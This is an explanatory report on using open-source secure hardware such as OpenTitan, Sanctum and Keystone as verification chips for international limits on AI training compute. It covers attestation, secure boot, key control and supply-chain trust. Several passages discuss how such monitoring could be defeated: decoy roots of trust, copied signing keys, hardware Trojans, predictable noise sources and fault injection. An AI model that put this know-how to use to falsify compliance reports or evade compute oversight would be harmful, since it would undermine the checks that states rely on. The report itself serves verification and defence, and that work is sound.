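# Open-source secure hardware as a basis for AI verification chips

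## What a verification chip must do, and what open hardware means

A verification chip is a small secure computer that a state could attach to or build into its AI hardware so that another state can check whether the first is keeping an agreement. The idea comes from AI verification, a young field that borrows from nuclear arms control and computer security. No treaty relies on such a chip yet, but engineers have built several of the parts it would need and published the designs. OpenTitan is a chip that protects the start-up of other chips. Sanctum and Keystone isolate one program from the rest of a computer, and CHERI processors limit the memory that each part of a program can access. How useful these would be depends on what a treaty would require and how much their makers have published.

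### A promise about computation

Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all the work of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, calls such a limit a compute threshold. Negotiators can set it as a total, in FLOP, or as a speed, in FLOP per second. The total is probably harder to monitor. If one AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a data center with 10,000 such chips reaches the limit in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. By then each chip has done only 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth of the limit, so no single chip's count reveals a violation. Monitoring the total therefore requires counting the operations on every chip, adding up the counts that belong to one training run, and reporting the sum.

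Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off any AI hardware whose use the treaty's technical body could not verify well enough, and someone would have to keep confirming that it stayed off. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes that verification tools are not ready to deploy, so a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Better tools would let them turn back on.

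*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one form of the device, the flexHEG, in which a "guarantee processor" shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors what goes in and out of the chip. Many such devices would combine their FLOP counts and sign a statement that a model's total was below some limit, without revealing the exact figure. They could not detect chips that a state has hidden elsewhere. Finding those would require inspectors, satellites and intelligence agencies.

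### Prover and Verifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the two sides the Prover and the Verifier, terms taken from a 1985 computer security paper. The Prover is the state that tries to show it is complying, whether or not it is. The Verifier is the state or international body that checks. In an agreement between rivals, each state may well be both at once.

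The Verifier fears a device that reports a total under the limit while the data center far exceeds it. Most security engineering doesn't face this problem in full, because a bank or a cloud customer can usually trust the company that designed the chip, or at least the factory that made it. Baker and colleagues allow for the case where none of the parties can be trusted, because one government may direct the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this was very different from the threats they normally plan for.

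The Prover, by contrast, worries that the device will leak its secrets. A device that can count a data center's work sits close to model weights, training data and possibly military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, and finds the same tradeoff in older inspections. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he thought that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack him. The Prover also faces a risk of sabotage. In one optional version of the flexHEG, an attempt to open the enclosure blows microscopic fuses on the AI chip and permanently disables it. Petrie and colleagues keep that circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but a Prover with billions of dollars of chips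 at stake would want to confirm this for itself.

Either state would trust a device it supplied itself, but the other would then refuse it. The flexHEG proposal addresses this with a fully open-source design, so that both sides can audit the same chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, instead places a gateway on the cables between a data center and the outside world. The gateway sends the Verifier only short fingerprints of the traffic, and passive optical splitters let the Prover read every bit that leaves on that line. No processor in the gateway needs the trust of both sides. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues chose this arrangement because a survey by Ilhan and colleagues had found that no single technique for checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Any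 open chip meant to serve two rivals has to overcome the same limitation.

### One report, from power-on to the Verifier's check

In remote attestation, the device signs a statement about which code it is running, and a distant party can check that statement. This relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any file into a short string, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. To make a digital signature, the device uses a private key that should never leave it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and the message is unaltered.

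When the device powers on, it first runs code from read-only memory (ROM), whose contents were fixed at the factory. This memory and the circuit that guards the private key form the root of trust, the small part of the device on which all later checks depend. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the internet engineers' reference document on attestation, describes a device with three layers: the ROM, a bootloader (a small program that loads the rest) and the operating system's kernel. The ROM code takes a hash of the bootloader before the bootloader runs. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel, and the kernel could do it for an application, which in the treaty's case is the program that counts operations. Each layer must be hashed before it runs because a malicious program that ran first could falsify its own record. For the same reason, the bootloader must not be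 able to change the ROM code's record of it, so the ROM code either signs that record or stores it where the bootloader can't reach it.

Secure boot uses the same chain for a different purpose. At each stage, the running code checks a signature on the next piece of code and starts it only if the signature is valid. This stops unapproved code from running, while attestation lets an outsider know which code started. A treaty's Verifier would learn little from secure boot alone, since the approving signature may come from a company under the Prover's control.

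The Verifier can now query the device by sending it a random number. The device puts this number into a report with the recorded hashes and the counting program's result, "below the limit", and signs the report with its private key. The Prover cannot replay an earlier report, because it would contain the wrong random number. Harack and colleagues suggest repeating this exchange every few seconds, which would leave the Prover little time to alter the hardware unnoticed.

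Software at the other end checks the report. (*RFC 9334* calls this software the "Verifier"; elsewhere the word means the state or body that does the checking.) The software needs an endorsement, which states that the public key belongs to a genuine device of a known type, and reference values, which are the hashes of the approved code. Both must come from a source other than the device. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the Verifier accepts that the approved program produced the result.

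In commercial systems, the vendor usually provides both the reference values and the endorsement. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, points out that Intel designs and manufactures the hardware behind SGX and TDX, its technologies for isolated computation, and also runs the service that confirms their reports. Two rival states have no such vendor in common. Baker and colleagues suggest that Prover and Verifier produce the reference values by jointly simulating an approved start-up and recording the hashes together. The endorsement is harder to provide because it depends on who handled the key.

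The signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the report. Anything more depends on other components working correctly. Engineers call these components the trusted computing base. Here they include the ROM, the key circuit, the processor, every layer of software up to the counting program, and the connection to the AI chip. Designers try to keep the trusted computing base small because people have to examine all of it. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than a thousand security flaws in it in recent years. By contrast, Baker and colleagues note that some open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines on one computer separate, have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told them that such a hypervisor, after extensive auditing, would be adequate even for high-stakes uses.

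No lower layer checks a chip's start-up code, so malicious code there could falsely report that nothing is wrong. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors may have to open a chip and scan the memory that stores this code. Accidental flaws in a boot ROM can also last for the life of the chip, because the maker often cannot change the ROM after manufacture.

### From source code to finished chip

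Chip designers write most of a digital chip as source code called RTL (register-transfer level). It describes how data moves between small stores called registers and what logic acts on it along the way. In a one-line example from Flashbots, an output F is the opposite of "(A and B) or (C and D)". Software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. More software places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDS. This step needs a process design kit from the foundry, the factory that will make the chip. The kit contains the standard building blocks for one process node, a manufacturing generation named in nanometres.

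Baker and colleagues see two obstacles to a Verifier rerunning these programs on the published RTL and comparing the output with the layout. The programs may give a different result each time, and running them on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

Specialists use the layout to make masks, the stencils through which the foundry prints each layer onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Other firms cut the wafer into chips, test them and seal them in packages. As many as ten parties may get access to a chip along the way. At some point the chip also gets its private key. A company can generate the key outside the chip and load it in, or the chip can generate its own from electrical noise or from tiny random differences that arise in manufacturing.

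| Stage | What comes out | What an "open-source" chip normally publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the design | RTL | Most of it, except blocks licensed from other firms |
| Translation into gates | Netlist | Sometimes |
| Placing and routing | Layout (GDS) | Rarely; the foundry's secrecy terms usually forbid it |
| Mask-making and printing | Masks, wafers | Nothing |
| Testing and packaging | Finished chips | Little beyond specifications |
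| Key loading | A private key | At most the procedure, since the key must stay secret |

### Five kinds of openness

The phrase "open-source chip" can refer to at least five different things. In the weakest sense, it means a chip with an open instruction set. An instruction set is the list of commands that software can give a processor. RISC-V, the best-known one that anybody may use, is a specification and does not determine the circuit. According to SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, designers first work out an internal organisation that fits the specification and then write it in RTL. A company can sell a RISC-V processor and keep all of that RTL private.

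Open RTL goes much further, because outsiders can read the circuit. A recent example is the Baochip-1x, a RISC-V security chip that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes on a 22-nanometre process. The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang describes it in *Baochip-1x* (2026), on his blog bunniestudios. Anyone can download the RTL for every part that computes on data. The internal bus, the USB connection and the analog parts remain closed. Huang compares these to wires, since data should pass through them unchanged, but he concedes that nobody can definitively rule out a backdoor in them.

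One reader who commented on the post had examined the published RTL for the chip's encryption block, which came from a company called Crossbar. The reader objected that the block's protection against side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from power use or timing, followed a scheme that researchers had broken by 2005. Huang had not designed or reviewed the block and found the criticism quite plausible. Crossbar has since published a response. This exchange could hardly have happened with a closed chip, but the usual incentives favour closed chips. Under Common Criteria, the main certification scheme for secure hardware, a flaw counts for less if secrecy makes it harder to find, so an open chip is likely to score worse.

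Open RTL can still depend on closed design tools. Synopsys and Cadence dominate the market for software that turns RTL into a layout, and a licence costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year. Reviewers who have read all the RTL still have to trust that a closed program translated it correctly.

The largest gap is in open manufacturing data, meaning the layout and the foundry's design kit. Foundries keep their kits secret because the kits reveal how the factory works, and their confidentiality agreements also cover any layout a customer makes with one. A Verifier who photographs the inside of a chip may therefore have no official layout to compare the picture with. Open kits exist for old processes. The most advanced that Flashbots names is for a 130-nanometre process from the American foundry SkyWater, while the newest factories work at around 2 nanometres. Even the step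 from 130 to 28 nanometres can make a twentyfold difference in cost and a five- to tenfold difference in power or speed. Huang estimates that the world may need more than a decade to reach an open silicon ecosystem that can produce competitive chips.

This is less discouraging for a treaty than it sounds, because a separate device that monitors an AI chip may not need the newest manufacturing process, even though the AI chip does. Chips made with older processes are also easier to inspect. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a finished leading-edge chip, with tens of billions of transistors over dozens of layers, without destroying it. Reliable imaging is feasible for simple chips with much larger features.

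Finally, the firmware, the low-level software that ships with the device, can be open. A chip can have public RTL and secret firmware, or the reverse. Open firmware helps with attestation because the Verifier can compile the source code and compute the reference hashes itself, provided that the same source always compiles to the same file. By contrast, the security of Intel's SGX and TDX depends on microcode, the lowest layer of their software, which outsiders cannot audit.

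### Five questions for any design

A state that had to rely on one of these chips, as Prover or as Verifier, would need answers to the following.

1. Is the design free of backdoors? When the designer may be an adversary, a chip that matches its drawings perfectly can still betray its user, because the fault may be in the drawings. Publication lets more people search. Harack and colleagues propose large cash rewards for flaws, and they expect open testing to reach a level that even the great powers would struggle to match alone.

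2. Does the chip match the design? Somebody along the way may have added a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. The established check is delayering, in which a laboratory strips the chip layer by layer and photographs each one. That destroys the chip, and no known method proves that the next one off the line is identical. Partial checks can still help. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, Huang shows that infrared light reveals every block of working memory on a chip, so an owner can count the blocks against the published RTL. An extra one would be a good place to hide code from the device's own measurements.

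3. Who controls its keys? A company that loads a private key into a chip can keep a copy, and with that copy it can sign false reports on any laptop. The designer usually also holds the authority to sign firmware updates, which is enough to replace an honest counting program with a dishonest one.

4. Does it survive an owner who attacks it? The Prover may have the device in its own building for years, with good laboratories nearby. Baker and colleagues see the greatest need for strong hardware security in exactly this situation, where the Prover operates equipment that came from suppliers the Verifier does not trust.

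5. Does it see what the AI chip does? Baker and colleagues warn that a root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip and correct in every detail but with no working connection to the rest. Even a real connection may show too little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists a cap on total training compute among the things that attestation might one day prove. It also cites an assessment by Heim and colleagues that nobody can currently verify an AI workload in detail without looking directly at the customer's code or data, which is the access that a Prover is least willing to give.

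## OpenTitan, an open root-of-trust chip in production

OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, and laptops containing it have been on sale since March 2026. A verification device would need its own root of trust, so OpenTitan gives a good idea of how much assurance an open chip can offer today.

### From a Google project to a chip on sale

Google has put dedicated security chips in its devices since 2009. At first it bought them from suppliers that revealed little or none of their source code, so it could not fully establish how secure the chips were. By 2014 it had concluded that it needed its own design. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) gives this history as the background to OpenTitan, which Google launched in 2018 with a coalition of companies and universities. Members include ETH Zurich, the disk makers Seagate and Western Digital, and the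 Taiwanese chip company Nuvoton. lowRISC, a nonprofit in Cambridge, England, hosts the project.

According to OpenTitan's own timeline, the partners announced the project in November 2019, froze the first chip's RTL in June 2023, and finished the design for the foundry that November. Validated chips were ready in February 2024. Nuvoton began production a year later, and the first Chromebooks with the chip shipped in March 2026, almost three years after the RTL freeze. A state that wanted to change the circuits, not just the software, might face a similar wait.

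A verification chip would work in data centers, where OpenTitan's record is less clear. In March, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) said that the chip would be deployed in Google's own data centers "later this year". As of early December, neither Google nor lowRISC appears to have announced this deployment, and the project's timeline has no entry for it. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a November paper on flaws in root-of-trust chips, names only Chromebooks as products that contain OpenTitan, although four of its five authors did the work at Google. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute that tested the chip, says in one passage that the chip will go into data centers "soon" and in another that it is already in servers. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture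 at Google* lists OpenTitan among the open projects that Google uses in its Titan data-center chips, but that could mean that the Titan chips share circuits with OpenTitan, not that Google uses Nuvoton's part.

The name OpenTitan covers several designs. The Chromebook part follows Earl Grey, a complete chip in its own package. Darjeeling has many of the same components, but a company builds it into a larger chip. The chip startup Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had loaded the keys into a root of trust of this kind. For verification, a separate chip has the advantage that an inspector could remove and examine it, whereas a built-in block is harder to disconnect from the processor it guards. Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-center chips, reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits. The OpenTitan project is also working on a second generation of Earl Grey and, according to lowRISC's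 *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026), on a smaller block for wearable devices.

### Inside Earl Grey

Earl Grey is a small computer with a 100-megahertz processor, 128 KiB of working memory and 1 MiB of flash storage. It is far too slow to read an AI chip's traffic directly. Many of the features in OpenTitan's datasheet protect against an attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. The attacker may use side channels or fault injection, which means disturbing the chip with a voltage change, a laser or an electromagnetic pulse to cause an error the attacker can exploit.

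The processor is a RISC-V core called Ibex. Earl Grey contains two copies of it that run the same instructions in lockstep, while another circuit compares their outputs. If a laser pulse makes one copy skip an instruction, the outputs differ and the chip raises an alert. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to cause the same error in both copies. The core can also insert dummy instructions, and its clock jitters, which makes it harder to time a pulse or align thousands of power measurements.

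OpenTitan's *ROM* explains that the foundry writes the 32 KiB boot ROM while making the wafer. A separate 2 KiB one-time-programmable memory (OTP) holds data that must differ between batches or individual chips, including the public keys for checking firmware and the start-up settings. Each OTP bit can be changed only once.

The OTP also records whether the chip is in testing, in development, in production or back at the manufacturer for repair, and a life-cycle controller reads this record. The boot code accepts test keys on chips in testing or repair but never on chips in production. Many engineers may have handled a test key, and without this rule anyone who had one could load their own firmware onto a working device.

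The key manager holds the chip's secret root key and derives other keys from it. Software can use a key through the key manager but can't read the root key or the intermediate secrets. The key manager derives the first intermediate secret by combining the root key with information about the individual chip, its health state and the contents of its ROM. If any of that information changes, the key manager derives a different secret.

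Earl Grey has separate circuits for encryption (AES), hashing (SHA-2 and SHA-3) and the large-number arithmetic behind common digital signatures. Designers can protect such circuits by masking, which means splitting each secret value into random pieces and computing on the pieces, so that the power use at any moment reveals little about the secret. In Earl Grey, the SHA-3 circuit has masking but the SHA-2 circuit does not, according to *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan* (Philipoom, 2024), an engineer's account of adding a new signature to the boot ROM. The missing masking makes no difference when the chip checks a signature, since everything involved is public, but it could matter if a treaty program ran a secret key through the SHA-2 circuit.

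Finally, the alert handler collects alarms from all the other parts. Each alarm first goes to the software as an ordinary interrupt. If the software does not deal with it, perhaps because an attack has disabled the processor, the alert handler starts a second response in hardware.

### From reset to the owner's code

Two parties decide what Earl Grey runs. The Silicon Creator is the company whose keys go into the chip at manufacture. The Silicon Owner is whoever currently controls the chip, and ownership can change. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes three successive boot stages: the ROM, a replaceable extension called ROM_EXT that the Silicon Creator signs, and the owner's bootloader. The document already lists the second generation's post-quantum signature scheme, ML-DSA, whereas the chip in Chromebooks uses SLH-DSA.

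At reset, the hardware allows only the ROM code to run. The ROM code can read the flash memory but cannot yet execute code from it. The flash has room for two copies of ROM_EXT, and the ROM code tries the one with the higher security version first. If that copy fails the signature check, the ROM code tries the other.

Each copy begins with a manifest, which contains its signatures and the matching public keys. An attacker could write a false ROM_EXT, sign it with their own key and put the matching public key in the manifest. The ROM code therefore accepts a key only if the OTP also lists it. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes four key slots for each of the two signature schemes. A slot can go from blank to provisioned to revoked, even after the chip has left the factory.

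The ROM code then computes a SHA-256 hash:

digest = SHA-256(usage constraints ‖ rest of the image)

The symbol ‖ means that one string follows the other. The usage constraints can include the chip's identifier and its life-cycle state. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* specifies that the ROM code reads these values from the hardware and ignores the ones in the manifest. If somebody copies an image signed for chip 1 onto chip 2, the hash differs and the signature check fails. A signer can therefore approve a program for a single identified device.

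Every image needs a signature made with ECDSA, a widely used scheme that a large quantum computer could break. The ROM can also require a second signature made with SLH-DSA (formerly SPHINCS+), whose security depends only on hash functions. Checking this second signature takes about 9.3 milliseconds. Philipoom writes that the engineers kept ECDSA because the new SLH-DSA code might contain a bug. When the ROM requires both signatures, an attacker has to defeat both checks. However, the manufacturer turns the SLH-DSA check on or off in the OTP, so a chip that supports it may not use it.

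The last step of a signature check is a comparison between a computed value and an expected one, and this is the obvious place to inject a fault. If the program stored the outcome as 0 or 1, one flipped bit would be enough. The ROM code instead has to build a particular 32-bit number, U, which unlocks the flash for execution. The engineers split U in advance into shares x₀, x₁, … that combine to U under XOR (⊕), an operation that outputs 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. For each 32-bit word in the comparison, the code updates a running result, which starts at zero:

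result ← result ⊕ computed word ⊕ expected word ⊕ next share

Two equal words cancel out, so a valid signature leaves only the shares, which combine to U at the end. If any pair of words differs, an extra check permanently corrupts the result.

To handle two signatures, Philipoom's team replaced U with two numbers, A for ECDSA and B for SLH-DSA. They chose these numbers, together with the OTP codes for "on" and "off", so that

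A ⊕ off = U and A ⊕ B ⊕ on = U.

On a chip with the SLH-DSA check turned on, a valid ECDSA signature alone gives A ⊕ on, which unlocks nothing. MacDonald and colleagues describe a similar safeguard in ROM_EXT, which stores "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4, so turning one into the other requires flipping eight bits.

Once ROM_EXT is running, it checks the owner's bootloader in much the same way, using the owner's keys. It also prepares the chip for remote attestation. The simple device in the previous section signed everything with one private key, but Earl Grey has a chain of keys that follows an industry standard called DICE. The manufacturer certifies the first key, which depends on the root secret. ROM_EXT then mixes a hash of its own code into the key manager to get a second key, and a hash of the bootloader and the owner's settings to get a third. Each key signs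 a certificate for the next. If somebody changes the bootloader, the third key changes and its new certificate shows a different hash. A Verifier who knows the approved hashes can follow this chain from the manufacturer down to the owner's code.

ROM_EXT makes its own memory unwritable before it starts the bootloader. The Silicon Creator's keys are then inaccessible until the next restart. The owner is responsible for everything after the bootloader, including any program that counts operations, and has to continue the chain of hashes.

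The post-quantum protection probably does not cover attestation. Philipoom's team removed everything from the SLH-DSA code except verification, so the ROM can check SLH-DSA signatures but cannot make them. Google lists post-quantum attestation as a feature of the second generation. A future adversary with a quantum computer might forge the present chip's attestation reports, even though it could not get false firmware past the SLH-DSA check.

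### Changing the owner

Most security chips remain under one company's control for life, but Earl Grey's owner can transfer control to someone else without the manufacturer's help or interference. OpenTitan's draft specification gives each owner three main keys: an owner key, which signs the configuration, an unlock key and an activate key. Using separate keys allows the most valuable one to stay offline. A transfer to a named new owner goes as follows.

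1. The current owner signs an unlock command with the unlock key. The command contains the next owner's public key and a random 64-bit number stored in the chip, which prevents anyone from reusing an old command.
2. The chip restarts. ROM_EXT checks the signature and opens a page of flash memory for a new configuration.
3. The new owner receives the chip and writes a configuration that contains its own public keys and carries its signature.
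4. After another restart, the new owner loads its firmware into the unused half of the flash. If this firmware does not start, the chip falls back on the old half and the new owner can try again.
5. The new owner signs an activate command. ROM_EXT locks the chip to the new configuration and generates a fresh random number.

In a looser version, the first command does not specify the next owner, and the chip accepts any new owner. An owner can also rule out transfers by choosing an update mode in which the unlock key works only for changes by the same owner. An earlier version of the specification, kept in the code repository of Google's Open Se Cura project, describes a third option, in which the factory permanently fixes one owner.

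Some details are unfinished. The last step in the draft includes erasing the previous owner's firmware, but the matching field in the activate command is marked as unimplemented. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, a shorter overview, the departing owner wipes its secrets before the transfer begins, which is safer. The ownership commands also rely on ECDSA alone for now.

Ownership transfer gives the new owner control of the application, but the Silicon Creator keeps its role. The new owner needn't trust previous owners, because ROM_EXT comes from the Silicon Creator and they could not change it. But the new owner must trust the Silicon Creator, which can sign a new ROM_EXT at any time and certified the first key in the attestation chain. If a chip loses its entire owner configuration, only the company that set up that batch of chips can recover it.

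### What tests and outsiders have found

Google reports that tests of Earl Grey exceed 90% in both code coverage and functional coverage, for the separate blocks and the whole chip. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercise. Functional coverage is the share of situations the tests have produced from a list the engineers drew up beforehand. The test suite has more than 40,000 runs, carried out nightly according to Google and several times a week according to OpenTitan's website. These coverage figures are good for commercial hardware, and few makers of security chips let outsiders rerun the tests. The figures measure how thoroughly the team has looked for departures from the specification. The tests could still miss a backdoor that responds to one secret input, because nobody would have put that input on the list.

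Simulated tests are also of little use for assessing laser attacks and power measurements, so Fraunhofer AISEC examined engineering samples and production chips in its laboratory. It assumed a very strong attacker with physical access to the device. The team exposed the silicon by chemical etching and precision milling, then used the faint light that working transistors emit to find the security-critical parts. It tried to extract keys through side channels and to alter the chip's behaviour by injecting faults, for which it had laser and electromagnetic equipment. The targets included the Ibex core, the memory, the large-number accelerator and the encryption circuits. lowRISC supplied firmware that made the attacks easier to set up.

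The outcome is harder to judge, because Fraunhofer AISEC's two accounts include no list of weaknesses, no measurements and no indication of whether an attack recovered a key. In the announcement that it was joining the project as a testing partner, the institute reports that the work led to "several hardening measures" for future versions of the silicon. This suggests that the testers found something worth fixing, and that chips already in Chromebooks may lack some of the fixes. A Verifier could not rely on such a summary, but it could repeat the work, because the project publishes its catalogue of side-channel and fault tests along with the software to run them. The institute also did the evaluation in cooperation with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, which is normal in the industry, but a rival state would ask for more independence.

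The laboratory's site, not the chip, holds a certificate at EAL7, the highest assurance level of the Common Criteria scheme. OpenTitan describes the chip as "designed to support" certification under the American standard FIPS 140-3 and under Common Criteria at EAL4+, with the most demanding grade of resistance to attack (AVA_VAN.5). It names no certificate that the chip has received.

Because the source is public, other researchers have found flaws without needing permission. Meza, Restuccia and colleagues used a simulator that tracks where secret data flows and found a potential leak in the controller of the one-time-programmable memory. They reported it with a proposed fix (IEEE Computer Society, *OpenTitan Security Verification*, 2025), and the project accepted their patch (*Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, 2024). In *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source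 Projects*, Ah-kiow and Tan (2024) manually reviewed OpenTitan's public bug reports and judged that 53% of the bugs had potential security implications. This share includes bugs that the team fixed during development, and it is probably high because nearly everything on a root of trust serves security. The more useful finding for a reviewer is that 55% of the fixes changed only one file, which means many hardware flaws are small and local.

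The most recent and cheapest search used Mjolnir, a group of AI agents that MacDonald and colleagues built to look for flaws in root-of-trust designs. One agent reads each source file along with a short description of what an attacker can do. A second tries to reject the first agent's findings, and a third writes a test to reproduce those it can't reject. A scan of ROM_EXT found three previously unknown security flaws for $47, and a scan of Earl Grey's top-level RTL found five more for $146. OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed all eight, seven of which the agents had reproduced in simulation.

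MacDonald and colleagues are withholding details of the flaws until the projects have fixed them. They also define flaws broadly, counting a missing defence even when an attacker would need a laser to exploit it. It is therefore unclear how serious the eight flaws are, or whether chips already on sale contain them. If the five RTL flaws are in those chips, no update can remove them from the circuits. There are probably more flaws to find. The RTL scan covered about 23,500 lines, while the project has about 446,000 lines of hardware code, including tests. When the researchers scanned part of Caliptra five times, 16 of the 25 issues they found appeared in only one scan.

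OpenTitan had been through seven years of development and a testing programme that few chips can match, yet a search using less than $200 of computing time found eight more flaws. This supports publishing the design, since a Verifier could run the same search on every new version before accepting it. But the Prover could also run it and keep the results to itself. *SYNFI (2022)*, which presents a tool for finding fault-injection weaknesses in OpenTitan before manufacture, notes that attackers can also read the design of any open chip. In a treaty, the advantage would depend on who searches longer and on whether the chips have already left the factory.

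### What stays closed

Google lists RTL, the code that tests it, integration guidelines and reference firmware among what the partners publish, but not a layout. OpenTitan's chip specification confirms that the flash memory and the source of random numbers are also missing, because both depend on the foundry's process. The public version, which engineers run on FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), only imitates them. For the remaining items below, the project's documents describe the digital side but don't say that the rest is secret. The gaps result from the foundry confidentiality terms that cover nearly all commercial chips.

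| Part of the shipping chip | What outsiders can read | What they cannot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | Controller | The memory array | Project documents |
| Random-number source | Digital wrapper and software interface | The analog noise circuit | Project documents |
| Clocks, power detection, sensors | Connections to the digital design | The analog circuits | Inferred |
| ROM, working memory, OTP | Controllers; source of the ROM code | The memory arrays | Inferred |
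| Standard cells | The RTL that software maps onto them | The foundry's gate designs | Inferred |
| Production layout and masks | Nothing | All of it | Missing from Google's list; otherwise inferred |

These parts carry different levels of risk. A memory array should return whatever the chip stored in it, and the open circuits around it scramble the data and can check it for errors. The analog block is more worrying because it supplies the clocks and resets that every other part depends on, and it contains the sensors that monitor the chip's physical condition. A malicious version could fail to report an attack or cause a fault at a chosen moment.

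The noise source affects secrets even more directly, because the chip uses its output to make keys and mask computations. Huang compared the closed parts of the Baochip to wires that pass data along unchanged, but a noise source creates the data. If a manufacturer replaced it with a circuit whose output looks random but follows a formula, anyone who knew the formula could predict keys that the chip generated for itself. Earl Grey's digital circuits run statistical health checks on the incoming bits, which catch a broken source but can easily miss a predictable one. The FPGA version already uses a pseudorandom sequence in place of real noise, and the published RTL around it is the same.

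## Sanctum and Keystone, open designs for isolated computation

An OpenTitan chip can attest to the program it runs, but it is too small for some of the work a treaty might require. For example, a Verifier might want to confirm that a set of model weights came from a declared training run. The checking program would have to read the weights, which takes a full-size server, probably in the Prover's data center. The Verifier can't trust the server's operating system, because the Prover administers it and could use it to falsify the result. The Prover may not trust it either, since a security flaw in Linux might let a third country copy the weights.

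An enclave, a region of memory and execution that the operating system cannot read or alter, addresses both concerns. Through remote attestation, the Verifier confirms that the agreed program started inside it, and the Prover knows that other software on the machine can't reach the weights. Both sides still have to read the program's source code. Lebedev, Hogan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanctorum* that nothing prevents an enclave from deliberately leaking its own secrets, so a Prover who accepted an unaudited program from the Verifier would gain very little.

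Intel's SGX provides enclaves on commercial processors. Sanctum and Keystone are university projects that set out to provide enclaves with published designs.

### How Sanctum divides memory and cache

*Sanctum* (Costan, Lebedev and Devadas, 2016) responded to two problems with SGX. Only Intel knew enough about the design to reason about its security, and Intel's threat model excluded side-channel attacks, even those that need only software.

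Many of these attacks use the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. The cores of a processor share the largest cache. If a victim's data pushes an attacker's data out of it, the attacker's next access takes longer, and from the delay the attacker can infer something about which addresses the victim used. Researchers have recovered encryption keys this way, and one team ran a cache attack from JavaScript on a web page.

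Sanctum's defence relies on caches placing data according to its address. Costan and colleagues explain this with a toy computer that has 256 KB of main memory, which the operating system allocates in 4 KB pages. Its cache has 512 sets and stores data in 64-byte lines. Bits 0 to 5 of an address give the position within a line, and bits 6 to 14 select the set. The page number starts at bit 12, so bits 12 to 14 are part of the page number and also help select the set.

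Those three bits divide memory into 2³ = 8 regions, each with its own 64 slots. If an enclave has pages only from region 2 and the operating system only from region 5, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

On an ordinary computer, each region would consist of every eighth page of memory. Disks and network cards work best with long unbroken stretches of memory, so Sanctum adds a small circuit that rotates the bits of the page number before the address reaches the cache. Rotating them by three places turns each region of the toy computer into a single 32 KB block. Costan and colleagues simulated a machine with 4 GB of memory divided into 64 regions of 64 MB each. Each core also has small private caches, which Sanctum empties whenever the core enters or leaves an enclave.

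The operating system could also infer a program's private data through address translation. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates to physical addresses using page tables. The operating system normally manages these tables, so it can make pages unavailable and log which ones cause page faults when the program tries to access them. That log can reveal private data. In Sanctum, each enclave keeps its own page tables in its own memory and handles its own page faults.

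Sanctum's isolation required changes around the circuit that looks up memory addresses. The processor uses the enclave's page tables for addresses in the enclave's range and the operating system's tables for all others. It also checks each table entry against a list of permitted memory regions and invalidates any entry that points outside them. A filter in the memory controller restricts devices that access memory directly, such as network cards, to one approved range.

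### The monitor and its attestation chain

Software called the security monitor controls these circuits. It runs in machine mode, the highest privilege level of a RISC-V processor. The operating system still allocates memory, but the monitor checks each allocation. When the operating system assigns a region to an enclave, for example, the monitor confirms that the region has no other owner and then configures the hardware.

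Cores store recent address translations, so every core must clear them before a memory region passes to a new owner. The monitor uses a counter to check this. When an owner gives up a region, the monitor increases the counter and records the new value for that region. Whenever a core clears its stored translations, the monitor records the counter's current value for that core. The monitor releases the region only when no core's value is lower than the region's.

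Sanctum's attestation chain has three certificates or signatures, which a Verifier checks in order.

1. The manufacturer certifies the processor's public key.
2. At start-up, code in ROM takes a hash of the monitor. The first time a given monitor runs, the code also creates a key pair for it and uses the processor's private key to sign a certificate containing the monitor's hash and public key. It then locks the processor's secrets until the next reset, so a malicious monitor can't produce a certificate with another monitor's hash.
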